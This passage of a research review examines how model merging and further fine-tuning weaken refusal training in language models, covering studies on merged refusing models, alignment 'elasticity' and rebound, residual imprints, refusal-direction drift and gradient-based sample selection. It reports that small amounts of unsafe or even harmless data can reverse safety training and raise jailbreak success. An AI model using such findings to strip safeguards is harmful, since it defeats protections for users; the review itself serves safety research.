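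The run with matched data was meant to separate the effect of vector size from that of the amount of training data. Matching the data cut the share of large weight changes (above 0.002) in the refusing model about fortyfold. Grading still stayed at 10.5% or below under averaging, SLERP and TIES, so the difference in data cannot fully explain the result. Combining DARE with TIES reversed the outcome, raising grading to 20.0% and lowering refusals to 29.2%.

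Choudhary and colleagues read this reversal as support for their account, since shrinking the refusal vector did shift the balance. But the merged model refused almost exactly as many jailbreaks and harmless requests as the original Gemma. The effect of the refusal training had more or less vanished, and grading was still worse than guessing. The paper also reports only one random draw of DARE. The researchers themselves note that the new refusing model was weaker even before merging, at 77% instead of 88%, so the control changed both the size of the vector and the strength of the behaviour. Rescaling the two original vectors to the same norm before merging would separate these effects. The researchers leave that to future work, along with trying unequal merging weights, which might preserve both behaviours better.

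They also looked for the attention heads each model needs by disabling heads and keeping the smallest set that preserved its performance. Of the 104 heads, the grading model needed 76 and the refusing model 63, with 46 in common. After plain averaging, the merged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusing model used, but just 13 of the 30 that only the grading model used. The lost heads were spread across all depths, so merging had not damaged one particular region. However, the SLERP merge is nearly the same model, and the same search on it kept 20 of those 30 grading heads. The search results must vary a good deal, which makes the counts weak evidence.

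One pair of models with a billion weights cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that finer safety judgments are more at risk than refusal when one parent has had far more training. Song and Zheng describe a related open challenge in medicine, where a merged model should also keep its factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty.

### Why merged RLVR models lose ability

Both of those Gemma models were trained with SFT. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR models interfere more when merged, even though reinforcement learning leaves sparser changes, which might be expected to interfere less. The table shows their results from averaging pairs of models trained for mathematics. The 1.5B models all started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 57.2% on GSM8K and 33.9% on MATH. The 7B models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 86.0% and 71.5% on the same benchmarks.

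| Pair | Training | GSM8K: parents | GSM8K: merged | MATH: parents | MATH: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR and RLinf, 1.5B | RLVR | 58.6%, 67.2% | 55.6% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% |
| RLinf and E1-Math, 1.5B | RLVR | 67.2%, 67.5% | 55.4% | 67.5%, 63.0% | 48.3% |
| lul-SFT and MiniMath, 1.5B | SFT | 60.1%, 76.6% | 70.1% | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% |
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, 7B | RLVR | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
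| MATH-RL and GPG, 7B | RLVR | 87.3%, 84.2% | 83.0% | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% |
| Oat-Zero and GPG, 7B | RLVR | 90.8%, 84.2% | 78.4% | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Aryabhata and Satori, 7B | SFT | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |

Every average of two RLVR models scored below both parents on GSM8K and MATH. (A third 1.5B pair has the same two merged scores as the first, probably because of a copying error.) Other merging methods mostly failed too, although merging RLinf and E1-Math with task arithmetic produced a model that scored 71.9% on GSM8K, above both parents. Its MATH score fell to 51.8%.

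The gain from merging SFT models is less general than the paper suggests. At 7B, the merged model beat both parents on GSM8K by more than seven points. On MATH, it beat the parents' average by 13 points, but only because Satori scored so low. It scored barely higher than Aryabhata or the model both parents started from. At 1.5B, the merged SFT model did worse than MiniMath on both tests.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the near-orthogonal directions of the RLVR changes and to what they call a sharp landscape of internal activity. To map it, they ran GSM8K prompts through two parents and their average, recorded the activity at one layer and reduced it to two dimensions. They then estimated the density of the points from all three models together and measured the curvature of the log density at each model's centre. A strongly negative curvature means that the model is on a narrow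 peak, while a value near zero or above means that it is on flat ground or between peaks.

The two SFT models had curvatures of −0.128 and −0.036, and the model made by averaging them had −0.065, so all three sat on one broad ridge. The two RLVR models had −1.245 and 0.027, and their averaged model had 0.139. Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging moved the RLVR model off the stable region into a gap.

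The picture is suggestive, but it doesn't predict performance very well. One RLVR parent also had positive curvature, yet it worked normally. The maps are of 1.5B models, and the SFT merge at that size lost ability on MATH even though it lay on a smooth ridge. The maps' two dimensions also leave out a third of the variation in the activity.

Direct conflict between weight changes explains even less. Wu and colleagues merged DeepScaleR with DeepCoder, a coding model fine-tuned from the same base model. Training had moved only 1.9% of the weights in opposite directions, yet averaging the two models produced one that scored 15.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 32.9% and 36.6% for the originals.

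The merged 7B models also scored 8 to 11 points lower on MATH than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If averaging had only weakened what RLVR taught, they should have scored about the same. Either the changes interfered with each other, as in the earlier example of two harmless changes that are harmful together, or the tests did not suit the merged models. For example, the parent models may work best with different prompt formats, in which case no format would suit the merged model well.

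When two models moved a weight in opposite directions, Wu and colleagues' repair method keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It then drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made and enlarges the rest. This raised the merge of MATH-RL and Oat-Zero to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, compared with 82.9% and 63.5% without the sensitivity rule. The repaired merge of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder scored 30.9% on HumanEval, twice the plain average's score. But all three repaired 7B merges still scored below the 71.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored on MATH before any RLVR.

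### Does the same apply to alignment learned by reinforcement?

Wu and colleagues measured only mathematics and code, so any conclusion about alignment is an inference. Preference training with DPO, which also teaches refusal, makes sparse changes much like those of RLVR. If merging fails because sparse changes from separate runs are incompatible, it could damage refusals learned through DPO just as easily.

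The size of the changes suggests the same conclusion, because RL usually changes the weights much less than SFT does. Suppose a developer strengthens refusals with a short stage of RL and then uses TIES to merge that model with a specialist trained with long SFT. If Choudhary and colleagues are right about the effect of size, TIES would resolve most conflicts in favor of the specialist's changes. The refusals would then be in the same position as the grading skill in their experiment.

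Mathematics may be a poor guide to refusal, though. A solution takes many steps, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 of them without a mistake only 61% of the time. A refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the answer, so it may survive larger changes to the weights. The safety of MergeAlign's medical model partly supports this, but its alignment vector also contained Meta's SFT, so the result is weak evidence about RL alone. A direct test would use RL to train two copies of one SFT model separately to refuse, merge them, and measure how often the merged model refuses plain and disguised requests.

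### Models that developers built by merging

The models in these experiments mostly come from teams that had no plans to merge them. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, designed its training around merging from the start. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the result, a model with 111 billion weights, far larger than those in most of this research. (Cohere (2026) has since released a successor, Command A+.)

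Cohere first trained a model to follow instructions, then used SFT to make six experts from it, one each for safety, code, mathematics, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. Cohere averaged the six into one model, trained six new experts from that model with preference training and other kinds of RL, and averaged those too. The last stage, called polishing, alternated between several kinds of preference training.

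The company chose the averaging weights by hand. SLERP and task arithmetic were more complicated and did not significantly improve the results. Giving an expert more weight usually helped in its own field, but the loss in other fields was much harder to predict. If the six experts were weighted equally, only a sixth of the safety expert's own change would remain.

Cohere left one expert at a time out of the merge and found that some experts damaged another's performance, which it called collisions. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared training data could cause collisions. Cohere therefore mixed some data from other fields into each expert's training. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was alone.

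With these precautions, merging preserved most skills, including those trained with RL. Scores on most reasoning benchmarks stayed within a few points of the reasoning experts'. On MBPP+, a test of short Python programs, the code expert scored 87.0% and the finished model 86.2%. The loss was larger on translating COBOL into Python, a rarer skill, where the code expert scored 64.6% and the finished model 55.7%. The contrast with Wu and colleagues' results suggests that RL-trained models can merge well if developers prepare them for it. Cohere's experts shared a recent starting point and some training data, and the code expert's RL included some ordinary SFT to keep it stable.

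Cohere's safety results don't show how much safety the two merges preserved, because the scores are for the finished model, after polishing. Cohere says that polishing had the biggest effect on how safely and helpfully the model responds, and that one of its purposes was to fix problems that merging had introduced. The finished model, Command A, gave safe responses to 70.4% of prompts that were likely to draw out unsafe content, compared with 30.2% for Command R+ Refresh, an earlier Cohere model. It refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 7.1% of those in a harder internal set.

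Developers of multilingual models have made more direct comparisons. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that merged models did better on both safety and general tests, although the balance between the two depended on the merging method. *BYOL* (2026) describes versions of Gemma 3 for Chichewa and Māori, each made by fine-tuning a model for the language and then merging it with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma. For Chichewa, raising the fine-tuned model's share from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score in that language from 36.9 to 51.7, while the English score peaked at a share of 0.3.

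The developers also tested for bias and toxicity before and after merging. The merged models came close to Google's Gemma, and the unmerged language models did worst. Farn and colleagues found the same benefit when they averaged fine-tuned models with their aligned parent. But the three benchmarks measure social bias and toxic language, not refusal of harmful requests. They are also all in English, so they don't show how the models respond to people who write in Chichewa or Māori.

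## Training an aligned model further

Many developers keep training an aligned model without merging or repairing it, and its refusals often weaken. The further training may be moving the model back towards its base model, or it may be changing the model in a new way that also makes it refuse less. A model can move back towards its base in its behaviour, in the probabilities it assigns to text or in its weights, and moving back in one of these ways does not imply moving back in the others.

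### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that further training tends to pull language models back towards what they learned in pretraining. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and argues that it arises because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal compressor uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token it assigns probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Pretraining minimizes the same quantity, apart from a constant factor. The compression rate on a dataset therefore measures how well the model fits that dataset.

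Ji and colleagues imagine one model of limited size compressing three datasets together: pretraining data $D_1$, alignment data $D_2$ and a small amount of new data $D_3$. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the normalized compression rates on the first two, with $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. When $k$ is large and $l$ is small, their theorem states that

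$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the new data change the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and dataset size plays the part of stiffness.

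The case for elasticity depends mostly on the experiments, because the theorem supports it less well than it seems to. Ji and colleagues define the normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise means better compression, but they interpret the rise in their theorem as a loss of fit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a little unrelated data improves the fit to both datasets. The theory also ignores the order of training. Alignment data are a tiny share of a model's training data, and they change its behaviour so much partly because they come last, an advantage that any later fine-tuning data share.

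### Resistance and rebound

One of the two predictions of elasticity is resistance, which means that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original distribution than to move back. To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, saving three checkpoints of each during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

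The backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint to the first and 0.235 going the other way. The gap was often much smaller on safety data. Between the first two checkpoints of Llama 2 13B, for example, the loss was 0.242 backward and 0.244 forward. The two directions also use different target texts, so if earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even without any resistance.

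Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model from its original behaviour, the faster the model returns to it. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off.

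The initial fall was also faster in larger models (among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (among TinyLlama checkpoints from after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). In further tests on film reviews, the same trend with pretraining appeared between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens, and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights showed rebound.

These experiments show that a small amount of opposing data can reverse a larger amount of fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence of a pull towards the base model, because unsafe examples teach unsafe answers directly, and a larger or longer-pretrained model may simply learn faster from them. The models with more safety training also lost their safety faster, which conflicts with the spring analogy, in which a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should stretch less.

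### What remains after behaviour returns

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model that behaves as it did before alignment has lost the effects of alignment. They first gave base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B a short round of general instruction training. In the main safety experiment, they trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe answers to reverse this, and then on safe answers again.

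Their theory begins with what supervised fine-tuning does. It raises the probability of the training answers, which they call the driving force, and lowers the probability of whatever else the model would have written, which they call the rebound force. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned reply. In the simplest case, where each reply is a single token, $S$ changes in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\left[(a-b)^{\top}p \;-\; S\lVert a\rVert^2 + (1-S)\lVert b\rVert^2\right]$$

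Here $p$ is the distribution of the training answers, $a$ is the model's distribution over aligned replies, and $b$ is its distribution over non-aligned replies. The first term is the driving force, and the other two make up the rebound force.

The quantity $\lVert a\rVert^2$ measures how narrow the aligned replies are. It is 1 if every refusal uses the same words and 0.1 if the model has ten equally likely refusals. For a model that refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways to comply, the rebound force is −0.89 with a single refusal but only −0.08 with ten equally likely ones.

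This formula has no term for the base model. Training pushes a model away from its most likely replies unless they are also common in the training data, so misaligned behaviour should be reversible too. Huang and colleagues confirmed this with models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice: a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour. The formula does not clearly imply that the most strongly aligned models are the easiest to reverse, because the factor $S(1-S)$ shrinks as $S$ approaches 1.

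They also varied the narrowness of the safety data, from one fixed refusal sentence to answers in ten different styles. Models trained on narrower data started equally safe but lost their safety faster in later training. This happened even when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety. However, those instructions were not a neutral test, because they came from the dataset that every model had already seen in its initial training.

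For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues stopped the reversal when the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original level. They then measured Gemma 2 2B's average log-probability per token on the first-stage data. The table averages their three runs, and values closer to zero mean higher probability.

| First-stage data | Before either stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
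|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Bad advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of behaviour, the model still gave each token of the safe answers about 1.4 times its original probability. A 50-token answer would therefore be about 20 million times as likely as it was originally, though it may still be far too unlikely for the model to write.

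Huang and colleagues call this residue a posterior imprint. Suppose a model originally refuses a request 20% of the time, with ten equally likely phrasings, so each has a probability of 2%. After safety training is applied and then reversed, the model again refuses 20% of the time, but nine in ten refusals now use the phrasing from the training data, which gives that phrasing a probability of 18%. If training on it resumes, the driving force is 0.9 instead of 0.1.

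As this predicts, models with longer first-stage training relearned faster when they returned to the same data. Likewise, a model that had learned to misbehave and then been corrected could become misaligned again within a few steps. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of effect for single facts. Earlier learning still made a fact easier to relearn after the model had mostly stopped giving it, and this advantage did not shrink as the model forgot more.

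The log-probability comparison is not fully controlled, because every model in the later columns had also gone through the reversal, while the model in the first column had not. The reversal used unsafe answers to similar requests, or reviews with the opposite opinion, which could themselves make the first-stage data more probable. A model trained only on the reversal data would show how much of the imprint comes from the reversal. The steady rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence, although models with longer safety training may also have needed a longer reversal.

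### Which predictions separate the two accounts

If a pull towards pretraining were the whole explanation, a model whose behaviour had returned to its starting point should keep no trace of its earlier training. It should assign that training data the same probability as it did originally, and relearn the data no faster than a model training on it for the first time. If the earlier training left an imprint, both measures should differ, and the difference should grow with the length of that training. The results favour the imprint account, subject to the reservation about controls.

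The accounts also differ over narrowness, because the elasticity theorem depends on the sizes of the datasets and not on how varied the alignment answers are. Huang and colleagues' account, however, leaves out the amount of pretraining, which Ji and colleagues found to strengthen rebound. Both accounts could be partly right, and Huang and colleagues describe their results as compatible with elasticity.

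### Why base-like behaviour does not prove a return to the base weights

VentureBeat (2025) reported that a small low-rank update made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model, behave much like a base model. Many different sets of weights can produce the same output, so this result does not show that anyone has recovered the original base weights.

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is $w_1 w_2 x$. In the base model, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, so the output is $6x$. Post-training lowers $w_1$ to 1, which changes the output to $3x$. Later training raises $w_2$ to 6, which restores the output to $6x$, but neither weight has its original value. Further training would also affect the two models differently, because adding 0.1 to $w_1$ raises the output by $0.3x$ in the base model and by $0.6x$ in the new one.

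A low-rank update to a few matrices likewise leaves post-training's changes to the other weights in place. Two models whose outputs match on ordinary text could still differ on unusual prompts. Only a comparison with the original base weights, which developers do not always release, could settle the question.

Behaviour can also change long before the model loses the abilities behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

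The time until the models stopped using the rules grew as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time until they could no longer interpret the rules grew as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues think the models lost the ability to interpret the rules because random noise in the updates gradually carried the weights away from their pretrained values. Penalizing movement away from those values postponed or prevented this loss. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

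If safety training works in the same way, it could suppress harmful answers without removing the ability to write them, and a little further training could bring those answers back. But over long training, these models' weights drifted slowly further from the base, with no sign of being pulled back toward it.

### Drift in the refusal direction

Fine-tuning on harmless data also rotates the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that controls refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this rotation in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. (This is not the Du group that compared refusal directions in base and aligned models.) They trained LoRA adapters on reasoning problems and general dialogue, recalculated the direction at several points and compared it with the original. The direction rotated most during the first of ten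 passes through the data, and it drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models.

Their remedy, ProCon, penalizes changes along the original direction. Let $r$ be that direction in one layer, $x_0$ the internal state for a training token before fine-tuning and $x_t$ the state now. The method adds

$$\alpha\,\bigl|\,r^{\top}x_t - r^{\top}x_0\,\bigr|$$

to the training loss, summed over layers and tokens. If the state contained 3 units of $r$ before training and contains 1 now, the penalty is $2\alpha$. Movement perpendicular to $r$ costs nothing. A strong penalty throughout training held back the new skill, so the best version applied it only at the start and then switched it off. The table shows this version with and without 1,000 added safety examples.

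| Measure | Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Anchored | Anchored, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |
| Reasoning accuracy | Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
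| | Qwen2 7B | 63.4% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Anchoring prevented much of the damage without reducing the gain in reasoning. In Llama 2, it did better than adding the safety examples alone (35.3%) or repairing the finished model with RESTA (49.0%). This is good evidence that drift contributes to the loss of safety. Drift is probably not the only cause, though, because Llama 3 still had an attack success rate of 38% with anchoring, and a milder penalty applied throughout training lowered the rate only to 63%.

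The drift does not show whether the model was returning to its base, because Du and colleagues compared each new direction with the aligned model's, and that similarity would fall whichever way the model moved. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also distinguishes two possibilities. Harmful prompts may activate an unchanged refusal region less strongly, or fine-tuning may change the region itself.

Part of the original refusal signal survives. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a test that applied the model's output head to the internal state after each layer to see which words scored highest there. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher. Such a model refuses less, like a base model, but still contains something that safety training strengthened.

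### Choosing training examples that do less damage

Some training examples weaken safety more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* ranks examples by the size of their gradient, which is large when the desired answer is very unlike what the aligned model would write. The researchers took 15,000 harmless instruction examples and trained each model on either the 3,000 with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. They then used KL divergence to measure how far each model's output probabilities were from those of the base and aligned models it came from.

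| Model | Training examples | Distance from base | Distance from aligned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The less safe a model became, the closer its output was to the base model's. This is the most direct evidence here for a return toward the base model, at least in output probabilities, though the return was partial. Even the least safe Llama model was much closer to its aligned parent than to its base. Style may explain some of the shift, because many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, while aligned models tend to write at length. Learning to answer briefly could make a model's output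 more like a base model's without any special connection to refusal.

The evidence from the weights is much weaker. The researchers compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the base weights, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the model. In the last layer's value matrix in Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for examples with gradients near the median size. In Llama the figures were −0.029 and −0.033, about the size expected for two random directions. The two groups did not differ in the middle layers of either model. Training moves weights against the gradient, so a positive similarity would mean the model moved away from the base, unless the researchers had reversed the sign.

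Selection still helped in practice. The researchers trained models on four tasks in turn, using only the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, attack success in Qwen2.5 7B was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% when training on everything and 31.1% when training on a random 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.3%, 44.2% and 31.9%. Average task scores were about the same or higher. Choosing the smallest gradients preserved safety even better but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Shrinking large gradients while keeping the examples hardly helped (31.2% in Qwen2.5), so the content of the examples seems to matter as well as the size of the updates.

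The method may not work in every setting. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 100 harmless examples did comparable damage whether the researchers chose them at random, for strong conflict with the safety gradient, or for weak conflict. The researchers selected by conflict with safety rather than by gradient size, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The four-task experiment also used LoRA adapters, which the same paper found limit the early loss of safety but protect less as training data grows.
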